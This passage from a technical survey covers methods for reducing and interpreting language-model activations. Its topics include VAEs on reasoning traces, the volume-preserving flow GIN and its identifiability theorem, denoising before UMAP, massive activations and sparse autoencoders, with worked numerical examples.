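Two projects from 2026 apply VAEs to activations recorded while a model reasons step by step. *GeoSteer* (Kazama, Shirafuji and Saito, 2026) trains a VAE together with a second model that predicts the quality of a reasoning step from its latent code, then steers the language model's activations towards codes with higher predicted quality. The quality scores determine the steering direction, so the method can work even if no single coordinate has a meaning, and so the impossibility theorem matters less here.

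Lv and colleagues instead use the uncertainty of the decoder, which predicts a variance as well as a mean for each output. They encode the activation at the end of a chain of reasoning and treat a low predicted variance as a sign of sound reasoning. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this score ranked a sound chain above an unsound one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining it with a measure of how the model's uncertainty about its answer changed along the way raised the figure to about 76%.

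They also used the scores as rewards when training Qwen3-1.7B. Rewarding only correct answers gave an average accuracy of 46.9% on four benchmarks. Adding the VAE score gave 45.2%, and adding both scores gave 51.8%. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 69.6%, 70.1% and 73.9%. The VAE score therefore seems to help only in combination with the other score.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from non-linearity. After PCA, Lv and colleagues rescale all 256 coordinates to the same variance, which gives the 256th component as much weight as the first. A linear VAE would then reconstruct the data equally well from any 32 orthogonal directions, so any structure the VAE finds must be non-linear or accidental. A natural control would be the distance from the mean in the same 256 coordinates, which needs no VAE. Their reported sensitivity tests vary the other measure's settings and the strength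 of the reward, but do not show how much the choice of β = 0.5 matters.

Adding noise to the codes can also worsen reconstruction in a way that no choice of β fixes. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, added a VAE's noise and KL term to sparse autoencoders trained on a one-layer language model with d = 512. The ordinary version, which keeps the 256 largest of 2,048 features for each token, explained 90% of the variance. With the noise and KL term, it explained 33% at β = 0.0001 and none by β = 0.01. With the noise but no KL term, it explained only 35%.

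The failure occurred because the program added noise before choosing which features to keep. The noise was at least 80 times the typical gap between the last feature kept and the first one dropped, so two passes over the same token selected sets of features that overlapped little more than random sets would. An ordinary beta-VAE does not choose which features to keep, so it avoids this failure.

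## GIN, an invertible network that preserves volume

A VAE encodes and decodes with two separate networks, so decoding only approximately undoes encoding. A *normalizing flow* is a single network that can run in either direction, so its inverse is exact. *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)* (Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe, 2020) introduces a flow that also addresses the ambiguity of the beta-VAE's coordinates. GIN uses labels to look for coordinates that match the true factors behind the data. But it produces as many coordinates as the activation vector has numbers, so it reduces the dimension only if the user discards some of them.

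### How a flow works

A flow f takes the d numbers of an activation vector x to d new numbers, w = f(x). Training shapes f so that w follows a simple distribution, usually a standard normal one. The model's density at x is

p(x) = p(w) × |det J|,

where J is the d × d table of slopes of f at x, and its determinant measures how much f stretches volume there. In one dimension, if f doubles lengths near x, the same probability covers twice the length after the transform, so the density at x is twice the density at w. Training maximises the average of log p(x) over the sample.

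This loss has no reconstruction term because an invertible network discards no information. Fragemann and colleagues note that flows therefore avoid the blurring of VAEs, but generally need more weights and take longer to train.

#### Coupling layers

Most flows get their inverse from *coupling layers*. The version in RealNVP, a flow that Laurent Dinh and colleagues introduced in 2016, splits the vector into two parts, a and b. Part a passes through unchanged, and two ordinary networks, s and t, use it to compute a scale and a shift for each number in b:

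a′ = a, b′ = b × exp(s(a)) + t(a).

Because a′ = a, the same networks can compute the same scales and shifts on the way back:

a = a′, b = (b′ − t(a′)) × exp(−s(a′)).

Computing the inverse doesn't require inverting s or t, so both can be as complicated as the user likes. Shuffling the coordinates between layers allows all of them to change.

The logarithm of a layer's volume change is the sum of the numbers in s(a). GIN sets the last of these numbers to the negative of the sum of the others, so the total is always zero and the layer preserves volume. NICE, an earlier flow, preserved volume by leaving out the scaling.

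Take the vector (1, 2, 3), and let the first number pass through unchanged. Suppose that for an input of 1 the networks return log-scales of 0.7 and −0.7 and shifts of 0.5 and −1. Since exp(0.7) ≈ 2.014 and exp(−0.7) ≈ 0.497, the layer computes

2 × 2.014 + 0.5 = 4.53 and 3 × 0.497 − 1 = 0.49,

so the output is (1, 4.53, 0.49). To invert it, read the 1, compute the same scales and shifts, and solve:

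(4.53 − 0.5)/2.014 = 2 and (0.49 + 1)/0.497 = 3.

A small box around the input becomes about twice as long in one direction and half as long in another, so its volume stays the same. If the first number were 5, the networks might return log-scales of −0.2 and 0.2 instead. Because the stretching varies from place to place, a stack of such layers can straighten curved data.

### What labels make possible

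*Non-linear ICA* tries to recover independent factors after an unknown curved function has mixed them. Without further information, it has the same ambiguity as the beta-VAE. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) proves that requiring the function to preserve volume isn't enough to remove the ambiguity.

An *auxiliary variable*, such as a class label recorded with each vector, can remove this ambiguity. Suppose two independent, normally distributed factors both have a variance of 1 in one class, but variances of 1 and 4 in another. Rotating them by 45° gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are still independent in the first class, but in the second they have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. A model that requires independence within every class therefore rules out this rotation.

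Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues turned this idea into a general theorem in 2019, for a known number of factors. Sorrenson and colleagues extended it to an unknown number, n. For normally distributed factors, their version assumes the following:

- An unknown invertible function produces the data, x = F(z, ε), from the true factors z₁, …, zₙ and noise ε that doesn't depend on the label u.
- Within each class, the factors are independent and normally distributed, with means μᵢ(u) and variances σᵢ²(u).
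- There are at least 2n + 1 classes. If λ(u) lists the values of μᵢ/σᵢ² and −1/2σᵢ² for all n factors, the 2n differences λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(u₂ₙ) − λ(u₀) are linearly independent.
- The model fits the distribution of x in every class perfectly, which in practice would take unlimited data.

Each true factor then matches exactly one learned coordinate:

zᵢ = aᵢwⱼ + bᵢ.

The factors can come back in any order, with a different scale, sign and zero point. The remaining coordinates contain only noise.

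The proof compares the log-density of x in two classes. The terms for the noise and the volume change are the same in both, so they cancel. This leaves an equation between a weighted sum of zᵢ and zᵢ² on one side and a weighted sum of wⱼ and wⱼ² on the other. With 2n such equations, every zᵢ and zᵢ² can be written as a weighted sum of the wⱼ and wⱼ² plus a constant. But the square of the expression for zᵢ must equal the expression for zᵢ². If zᵢ contained a wⱼ² term, its square would contain wⱼ⁴, and if it contained two different coordinates, its square would contain their product. Neither can appear in the expression for zᵢ², so zᵢ depends linearly on only one wⱼ.

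The theorem doesn't guarantee that GIN will isolate a factor that has the same distribution in every class. For example, if the label is the topic of a text, the guarantee may not cover the number of characters in the current line, which probably varies in the same way whatever the topic.

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) replaces labels with a sparsity condition on which factors influence which observed numbers. This condition may suit activations poorly, since a single feature often affects most of the numbers in a layer.

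### Telling factors from noise

GIN preserves volume so that its coordinates can be ranked by variance. PCA can rank its coordinates this way because a rotation doesn't change sizes. A standard flow gives every coordinate the same spread, so they can't be ranked this way. The proof doesn't depend on volume preservation, since the volume terms cancel for any flow.

GIN instead gives each class its own mean and spread for every coordinate, and minimises the average of

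(wᵢ − μᵢ(u))²/2σᵢ(u)² + log σᵢ(u)

over vectors and coordinates. Sorrenson and colleagues computed the means and variances from each training batch, so the first term always averages ½. Training therefore amounts to reducing the average logarithm of the spreads. Without volume preservation, the network could do this by shrinking everything towards zero. With it, the network has to find directions in which the data really are thin, and the coordinates along those directions end up with small spreads.

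However, preserving volume fixes only the product of the scales. A network could double one coordinate and halve another without changing the volume or the loss, so the loss alone doesn't guarantee that noise gets the smallest spreads. Sorrenson and colleagues justify the ranking by analogy with PCA, and the best evidence for it is their experiments.

### Recovering known factors

In the first experiment, each point had two informative coordinates, drawn from five labelled clusters, and eight coordinates of faint noise. A randomly initialised flow then scrambled all ten. Only two of GIN's ten coordinates had a large spread, and these matched the original two. GIN used 4,480 weights.

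GIN worked with 100,000 points but failed with 10,000, splitting one factor across two coordinates and giving three coordinates large spreads. It also split factors when the clusters overlapped too little or the initial learning rate was too low. It still succeeded with three classes, although the theorem requires five for two factors. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient but may not be necessary.

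The second experiment used 240,000 handwritten digits from EMNIST, a larger dataset related to MNIST, with the digit as the label. Each image has 784 pixels, and GIN produced as many coordinates. Sorrenson and colleagues judged the 22 with the largest spreads to be informative, mainly because changing any coordinate with a smaller spread had no visible effect on the digit. The first eight control global properties, such as height, slant and line thickness. The other 14 control local details; one, for example, changes only the lower right stroke of a 2. The sorted spreads showed a sharp drop that was absent from the PCA spectrum of MNIST.

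The 22 coordinates are a large reduction, but the theorem doesn't explain the result, because ten labels are enough for at most four factors. Some of the global coordinates also mix properties, such as width and slant. People judged what the coordinates meant by looking at the images, as with the PCA directions in *GANSpace*.

#### Distributions that GIN can't fit

If a flow preserves volume, the density at x equals the density at w, so the network can move dense regions but can't make any region denser or sparser. Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*, proved that such flows can't fit every distribution, however large the network. RealNVP's coupling layers, which can change the volume, don't have this limit.

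They also proved that a volume-preserving flow produces exactly as many peaks as its latent distribution. GIN gives each class a single peak, so it can't accurately represent a class that contains separate groups. This may be why GIN generated no sevens with crossbars, although about 5% of the sevens in EMNIST have one. Activations could cause the same problem. In the addition experiments on Qwen3-4B, each digit's cluster contained separate strands for different carries, so the digit alone would be too coarse a label.

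Draxler and colleagues suggest using a latent distribution with several peaks, or learning after training how the latent density falls with distance from the centre, but they leave testing these changes to future work. Sorrenson and colleagues suggest splitting the labels, which requires knowing about the groups in advance.

### Scaling GIN to a language-model layer

At d = 4,096, a coupling layer uses 2,048 numbers to compute 2,048 scales and 2,048 shifts. With one hidden layer of 2,048 units, this takes

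2,048 × 2,048 + 2,048 × 4,096 ≈ 12.6 million weights.

Twenty such layers have about 250 million weights, which take up 1 GB. Ninety-five passes over a million vectors, as many as Sorrenson and colleagues made over EMNIST, would take about 7 × 10¹⁶ multiplications. That is about 4,000 times as many as computing PCA's covariance matrix takes, but a graphics processor could still do them in hours. The amount of computation grows in proportion to N, and the trained network can transform new vectors.

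Suitable labels may be harder to find than computing time. A layer with 100 factors would need at least 201 classes. Using the current token as the label would give many thousands of classes, but 20 occurrences of a token in the sample are too few to estimate means and variances reliably for 4,096 coordinates. The factors would also have to be independent within each class. Sorrenson and colleagues call the choice of labels in less obvious situations an important open problem.

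The training objective is also less useful when activations lie near a thin manifold. Reducing the spread of a noise coordinate from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss by as much as reducing the spread of an informative coordinate tenfold. If 50 of the 4,096 coordinates are informative, about 99% of the terms in the loss come from the other coordinates. If the vectors lie exactly on the manifold, the loss can fall without limit, which is one reason to add a little noise before fitting.

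After training, a researcher could keep the k coordinates with the largest spreads, set the others to their means, and run the network backwards. This works for any values of the k coordinates, including ones that no input produced. But the reconstruction error could be larger than the spreads of the discarded coordinates, because GIN preserves volume but not distances. Its inverse can magnify a small coordinate, as the inverse in the three-number example doubles the third. PCA preserves distances, so discarding a small coordinate causes only a small error. A reinsertion test would have to use reconstructions from the k coordinates, since keeping all d returns the original activation apart from rounding errors.

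### Flows fitted to network activations

No published work appears to test GIN itself on the activations of an artificial neural network. In the closest work, *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) fitted a coupling flow to the activations of image networks, including a 2,048-number layer of the classifier ResNet-50. Unlike GIN, their flow doesn't preserve volume. The flow for the ResNet-50 layer had at least 100 million weights.

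They used pairs of images that share a property, such as two animals of the same species, instead of labels. They reserved a block of coordinates for each property and a residual block for everything else, then trained the flow so that the two images in a pair would have correlated values in the block for their shared property and independent values elsewhere. For 64 activations from a classifier of coloured digits, they assigned 22 coordinates to the digit, 11 to the colour and 31 to the residual.

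They then changed one block at random, inverted the flow, and ran the rest of the classifier on the edited activation. Changing the colour block hardly affected the predictions, but changing the digit block affected them strongly. In ResNet-50, the predictions were insensitive to whether an image was grey but often changed with the roundness of its contours. This is evidence that an exact inverse allows controlled edits, at least for properties the researcher has chosen in advance. The flow doesn't reduce the dimension, because the blocks together have as many coordinates as the original layer. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) extends the approach to recover information that a network's representation has discarded.

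Two projects apply flows to language autoencoders. *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks* (2023) fits a flow to the sentence vectors of an autoencoder built from BERT and GPT-2, to separate sentences by the roles their words play. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* describes adding a flow to a similar autoencoder whose weights stay frozen, and editing sentences in the flow's coordinates. The autoencoders' sentence vectors come from a bottleneck built to summarise whole sentences, so they may be easier to separate than residual-stream vectors.

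The largest experiment on ordinary language models uses a different kind of flow. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a billion unlabelled residual-stream vectors to turn random noise into realistic activations in small steps. The version for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, with d = 4,096, had 3.4 billion weights, and each training run took at most 5.6 days on one graphics processor. They found that the network had to be wide compared with the activation vector, so 250 million weights may be too few for a GIN of the same d.

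Luo and colleagues also mixed each activation with an equal amount of noise, had the model remove the noise, and put the result back into Llama. The loss rose by 0.05 nats, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder. But the noisy vector still has all 4,096 coordinates, so this doesn't show that a few coordinates would preserve Llama's behaviour. The procedure was more useful when applied to activations after steering, where it made the generated text more fluent for a given strength of steering.

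#### A warning about flexible maps

An invertible network can find structure that the model doesn't use. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether Pythia language models follow a simple algorithm to work out who receives something in sentences such as "Kristi gave it to". They transformed the hidden states for two prompts with an invertible network, copied some coordinates from one to the other, mapped the result back to a hidden state and ran the rest of the model from there. They trained the invertible network to make the outputs change as the algorithm predicts.

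With eight layers, the invertible network achieved nearly perfect accuracy on held-out prompts, even for a Pythia model with random weights that couldn't do the task. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model. GIN's training doesn't use the model's outputs, so this result doesn't apply to GIN directly. But it suggests that any flow should also be fitted to an untrained copy of the network as a control. A factor that appears equally clearly in both networks is suspect.

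### Flows with fewer coordinates

*Injective flows* build the reduction into the network. Their transform applies an invertible network to the activation vector, keeps the first k numbers and discards the rest. The inverse transform replaces the discarded numbers with zeros and runs the network backwards. It recovers a vector exactly if it lies on the learned k-dimensional surface, and approximately if it lies nearby. *Nonlinear Isometric Manifold Learning for Injective Normalizing Flows* (2022) lists several designs of this kind, including M-flow and Trumpets.

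*Learning identifiable and interpretable latent models of high-dimensional neural activity using pi-VAE* (2020) models recordings from biological neurons with a decoder that pads a few latent coordinates with zeros and passes them through several GIN blocks. It combines this decoder with a VAE's encoder and a version of the labelled theorem, so it is probably the most natural starting point for anyone who wants GIN's guarantees with fewer coordinates.

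Injective flows are harder to train because maximizing likelihood alone can produce the wrong surface. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) gives an example where the model's surface lies at right angles to the data. All the points then project to the same place on the surface, and the model can make the density there arbitrarily high, even though the projection has lost all information about where the points were.

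The usual remedy is to add a reconstruction term. *Rectangular Flows for Manifold Learning* (2021) does this for data with nearly 3,000 dimensions, but computing the volume term is slow. *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* (Sorrenson, Draxler and colleagues, 2023) replaces the invertible network with an ordinary encoder and decoder and estimates the volume term with less computation. Training took 1.5 to 2 times as long as for a plain autoencoder, regardless of k.

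The method that needs less compute has no exact inverse and reintroduces a sensitive setting, the weight β on the reconstruction error. (In a beta-VAE, β multiplies the other loss term, so raising it has the opposite effect.) Sorrenson, Draxler and their co-workers fitted a single coordinate to noisy points along a wave in two dimensions. With a low β, the coordinate captured the noise across the wave instead of the position along it. Only a sufficiently high β gave the intended result. They also tested the method on artificial, tabular and image data. Because the method uses no labels, its coordinates are as ambiguous as those of a VAE.

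## Removing noise before fitting

A trained network computes essentially the same activation vector every time it receives the same input, so activations contain almost no measurement error. Noise here means variation unrelated to the research question, such as differences in topic between texts when studying how the model counts characters. This variation degrades the results of methods that compare neighbours, such as t-SNE, UMAP and kernel PCA, more than those of PCA. Researchers therefore often remove it before fitting, at the risk of also removing information the network uses.

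### How noise reshuffles neighbours

Suppose ten directions in a layer with d = 4,096 each carry a signal with variance 1, and every coordinate also contains independent noise with variance 0.01. The difference between two vectors has twice the variance of either one, so the signal contributes an average of 10 × 2 = 20 to their squared distance. The noise adds an average of 4,096 × 0.02 ≈ 82, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

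The noise changes which vectors are nearest because the amount it adds to each squared distance varies by 1.8. Adding exactly 82 to every squared distance would preserve their order. In a sample of a million normally distributed vectors without noise, a typical vector's nearest neighbour is at a squared distance of about 0.9 and its 15th nearest is at about 1.5. Thousands of others are within a squared distance of 5. Once the noise is added, only one or two of the 15 true neighbours are still among the nearest 15, so UMAP would build its graph mostly from the wrong pairs.

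PCA works much better because it measures variance along one direction at a time. The noise makes up 80% of the total variance but adds only 0.01 to the variance in each direction. The ten signal directions have variances of about 1.01, while the estimated variances of the other directions range from about 0.009 to 0.011 in a sample of this size. If a researcher keeps 50 components that include those ten, the noise adds only 1.0 ± 0.2 to the squared distances, and more than half of the 15 true neighbours remain neighbours.

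Li and Wu (2022), in *Inverse Kernel Decomposition*, argue that having many observed coordinates makes t-SNE, UMAP and VAEs slower and less accurate. Their own non-linear method improves with more coordinates because it estimates the similarity of two vectors by averaging over all coordinates. The extra coordinates help only if they carry signal. The method converts the covariance s between two vectors into a squared distance of −2 ln(s/σ²), where σ² is the variance, so errors in s matter most for weakly related pairs. With σ² = 1, an error of 0.02 in s changes the squared distance by 0.05 when s = 0.8 and by as much as 1.0 when s = 0.05. Li and Wu either replace small covariances with the product of larger ones along a chain of intermediate vectors, or solve strongly related groups separately and join the results. Both versions start from an N × N matrix for N vectors, so they don't scale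 to a million vectors.

### PCA first, then scaling

Chang recommends reducing the data to 30–50 dimensions with PCA before running t-SNE, and using PCA before UMAP when the data has more than 100 dimensions. With 50 coordinates instead of 4,096, comparing two vectors takes about an eightieth of the arithmetic.

This protects the neighbour graph as long as the signal has more variance than the noise, but it can destroy rare features. The weekday circle in the earlier example accounted for only 0.001% of the total variance, so keeping just 50 components would almost certainly remove it before UMAP started.

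A coordinate with large values dominates Euclidean distances whether or not it matters. Scaling addresses this by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives them all equal weight. *Whitening* does the same to the principal components. This protects low-variance signals but also amplifies noise. In the example, 40 of the 50 retained components contain only noise. Whitening raises their variance from 0.01 to 1, so they now add 80 ± 18 to each squared distance, a spread ten times as large as before any cleaning. A researcher who whitens therefore has to be much stricter about how many components to keep.

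### Massive activations

Scale is a particular problem in language models because a few activations can be far larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found values of up to about 2,600 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median size is 0.2. These large values occur in the same two of the model's 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token, while in Mistral-7B they also occur at other punctuation and at words such as "and".

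Almost any token produces a spike when it comes first. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed each vocabulary item at the start of a text, and over 98% produced a spike in each of seven Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks create these huge values, and a few blocks near the end cancel them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the spikes to a single layer. A handful of tokens can therefore make the PCA plots of two neighbouring layers look very different.

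*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single direction holds at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length of the token vectors, measured from the origin, where M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others. In a text of 1,024 tokens whose first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, this lower bound is 10,000/11,023, or 91%. One axis of a two-dimensional PCA plot would then mostly separate the first token from the rest.

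These activations say almost nothing about the text, yet the model can't do without them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five question sets fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their mean values left it at 69%. Delisle and Tan ran a similar test on the first principal component, replacing its coordinate either with the overall mean or with the mean for the same position in the text. The table gives the loss in nats:

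| Model | Untouched | Overall mean | Mean for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.759 | 3.089 | 2.761 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 |

In the first three models, the position alone supplies nearly everything the later layers need from this component. A researcher can leave the component out of a map but has to restore it before a reinsertion test. In Qwen, the position isn't enough, possibly because spikes also occur at tokens that have no fixed place in a text. Dropping the first position may therefore leave some spikes in the sample, so a limit on vector length is safer.

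Removing the two affected coordinates is another option, but other coordinates can still dominate. Sun, Chen and colleagues also found 10 coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B that are moderately large for many tokens, and none of these were among the massive ones.

Rescaling every vector to unit length reduces the influence of the spikes without discarding any tokens. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) does this before applying PCA to six language models, and 30 components then explain 40–90% of the variance. These models normalise the residual stream at the input to each block, which limits the information lost by rescaling. But rescaling still removes the vector's original length, which affects how far a later block's output can turn it.

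### Maps of GPT-2 and LLaMA

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) tried several of these steps on GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*. They call the first model GPT-2 Large, but they count 12 blocks, which matches the small version. They recorded activations at six points in every block while the models processed passages from old books, using 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 of 2,048 for LLaMA. To save memory and time, they first reduced LLaMA's vectors from 4,096 to 512 dimensions with PCA.

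Ning and colleagues usually left out the first position because its norm was far larger than those of the other positions in both models. Vectors also grow longer with depth, so the last layers dominated when the researchers plotted all the layers together. After they converted every vector to unit length, PCA showed a steady progression from layer to layer.

They then compared what the attention and feed-forward parts of each block add to the residual stream. The two kinds of output occupied separate regions in PCA plots, whether or not the vectors were scaled to unit length, and in UMAP maps. They fitted UMAP to 100,000 vectors using cosine distance, which ignores length, and placed 500,000 others on the resulting map.

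Some of the LLaMA maps still had a few distant outliers that squeezed everything else into a small area. Vector length couldn't be the cause, and none of the vectors was close enough to zero for its direction to be meaningless. Ning and colleagues traced the outliers in two passages. One passage had a single outlier among 90,068 vectors, at a full stop. The other had 137, all at table-drawing characters and from the attention output of one block. The outliers from the two passages landed in the same place on the map, although their vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.08.

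Fitting UMAP to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000 made the outliers worse, and a full day of adjusting the settings didn't eliminate them. But attention and feed-forward outputs stayed separate in every run. Cleaning the data made this main pattern visible, though some features of the map were still unreliable.

### Averaging

Averaging reduces noise without discarding any direction. Repeating the same prompt does not reduce the noise, so the prompts have to differ in everything except the property of interest. If the noise is independent, averaging groups of 100 vectors divides its variance by 100, and the 82 ± 1.8 in the example falls to 0.8 ± 0.02. Averaging also shrinks the sample from a million vectors to 10,000.

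Ning and colleagues averaged activations over passages and middle layers to isolate the effect of a token's position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, and its averaged activations formed a helix in every pairing of the first six principal components. LLaMA encodes position inside its attention calculation. Its early positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud, a pattern that vanished in the later components.

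Averaging can also erase curvature. The average of points spread evenly over a quarter of a unit circle lies 0.9 from the centre, and the average over the whole circle is the centre. Averaging before a PCA transform gives the same points as averaging after it, because the transform is linear, but with UMAP the order generally changes the result.

### Kernel PCA denoising and added noise

Kernel PCA can remove noise from a vector by keeping only its top components and finding an approximate pre-image. This moves the vector towards typical vectors nearby, so the method can follow a curved surface that PCA would flatten. It can also remove what made the vector unusual, as it did with a handwritten 3 in Mika and colleagues' paper.

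The method also depends on the distances that noise distorts. In the example, a Gaussian kernel needs a γ of roughly 0.5 to distinguish close neighbours from slightly more distant ones. At that setting, the noise multiplies a typical kernel value by exp(−41), so the kernel matrix is practically zero off the diagonal. PCA therefore has to remove most of the noise before the kernel is computed.

Flows such as GIN may instead need a little added noise when the activations lie on a thin surface. The amount matters because the flow can't recover detail finer than the noise. Noise with a variance of 0.01 per coordinate, as in the example, would also ruin a neighbour graph, so only the flow should use the noisy copy.

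### Low variance and importance

The main objection to cleaning is that a network may rely on directions in which its activations hardly vary. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this in small networks trained to output two independent properties of their input, one easy to compute and one hard. The networks learned both reliably, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues note in *Representation biases* (2025) that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. When only two principal components were kept, a network still output the easy property perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four were kept. t-SNE showed the hard property somewhat better than PCA did, but not after the networks had learned enough easy ones.

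Language models can lose even more. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) gives the following results for PCA on GPT-2's middle layers. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better:

| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| all 768 | 100% | 47 |

These percentages overstate how much PCA kept. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 sample, one component holds about 97% of the variance, and a token's position almost entirely determines its value on that component. Even keeping 99% of the variance may therefore discard much of what distinguishes ordinary tokens. A fairer test of the usual procedure would fit PCA without the first position and leave that position's vectors unchanged in the network.

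Choosing better directions helps only up to a point. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026), keeping only 32 principal components of GPT-2's final layer raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. With coordinates chosen by their effect on the output, eight were enough to keep the added loss below 0.5 nats for 34% of tokens, but 39% needed more than 128. Rare tokens tended to need the most. Fifty dimensions may therefore be far too few for some kinds of token, even if they are plenty for others.

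Other results are more favourable to PCA. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, removing the second component from Qwen-2.5-7B left the loss almost unchanged, at 2.575 nats. In the TraNCE experiments, 32 components preserved nearly all of an image classifier's behaviour on a single class. High variance can also reflect something superficial. In a case study in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the top component at certain layers mainly removed the format of the response.

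A researcher can check whether PCA has removed information a task needs by putting the cleaned vectors back into the network before fitting UMAP or a VAE. If the behaviour of interest disappears, the later map can't explain it. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) instead learns which k directions to keep. The method projects every token's activation onto these directions, centred on a mean from neutral text, then runs the remaining layers and adjusts the directions to keep the output distribution as close as possible to the original. Repeating this for several values of k shows how many dimensions the task needs.

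Passing such a test doesn't prove that the discarded directions are noise. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that even a large change along directions the final readout barely uses has little effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that interventions on arbitrary subspaces can also give a misleading picture of how a model works.

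How well a reduced model appears to match the original also depends on the test inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to match nested brackets, then reduced the second attention layer's key and query vectors to as few as four dimensions. On bracket structures from the training data, the reduced models made the same predictions as the originals nearly 100% of the time. On new structures, which the originals handled almost perfectly, the reduced models' predictions differed considerably from the originals'.

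## Sparse autoencoders and locally linear models at scale

PCA simplifies an activation vector by discarding coordinates, some of which the network may use. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives the vector many more coordinates but sets nearly all of them to zero. A mixture of factor analyzers divides activation space into regions and fits a low-dimensional linear model to each. Researchers have trained both on at least a hundred million language model activations, and both have an explicit formula for converting their representations back to activation vectors.

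### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has M coordinates, where M is usually several times d. Its encoder and decoder are

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, and the entries of f are the amounts of each direction in x. The function σ makes most entries zero and leaves none negative. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. Their σ keeps an entry only if it exceeds a learned threshold. The basic loss is

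‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀,

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries. In practice, they penalise the squared gap between this number and a target set by the user. Older SAEs penalise the sum of the entries instead, and TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest entries.

With d = 4,096 and a dictionary four times as large, a sparse autoencoder gives each activation vector 16,384 coordinates, of which perhaps 64 are active. Because the number of coordinates increases, this isn't dimensionality reduction in the usual sense. A researcher studying one token can look at just the 64 active features, but describing the whole layer requires all 16,384.

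Delisle and Tan trained SAEs of this size on 20,000 batches of 4,096 vectors, or 82 million vectors including repeats. At d = 4,096, the two matrices hold 134 million weights (0.5 GB), and training takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ multiplications. This is roughly 2,000 times as many as PCA's covariance matrix needs for a million vectors, but training is still practical on one graphics processor. The numbers of weights and multiplications grow in proportion to M. The widest dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* have about a million directions, which at d = 4,096 would take 8.6 billion weights, more than Llama-3.1-8B has. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a decoder with up to 73 times fewer learned values, but with some loss of accuracy.

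### Reinserting the reconstructions

Many SAE papers rescale the loss from the reinsertion test so that 1 means the original loss and 0 means the loss when the activation is replaced with zeros, rather than with the mean vector. Zeros also remove the massive activations, so the loss with zeros can be very high. If the loss is 2.6 nats originally, 2.8 with the reconstruction and 11.0 with zeros, the score is (11.0 − 2.8)/(11.0 − 2.6) = 0.98, although the reconstruction has raised the loss by 0.2 nats.

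SAEs have improved on this test. Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component before training and added it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the damage to the model by up to 44% with the same number of active features. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares a new design with existing SAEs on three small models. At nearly equal sparsity, the new design raised the loss less in six of eight comparisons and tied in the other two.

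With 64 active features, Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs still missed 12–33% of the variance outside the first component. This is a large error, but smaller than that of PCA with 64 components.

McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their SAEs to preserve the model's outputs as well as to reduce reconstruction error. They ran the rest of the model on each reconstruction and penalized changes in the predicted probabilities. This trains an SAE directly for the reinsertion test, so the test is a less independent check on whether the SAE has described the activation correctly.

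### Seeds and dictionary sizes

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds find partly different features. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as shared if the other SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Across ten models, 44–68% of features were shared.

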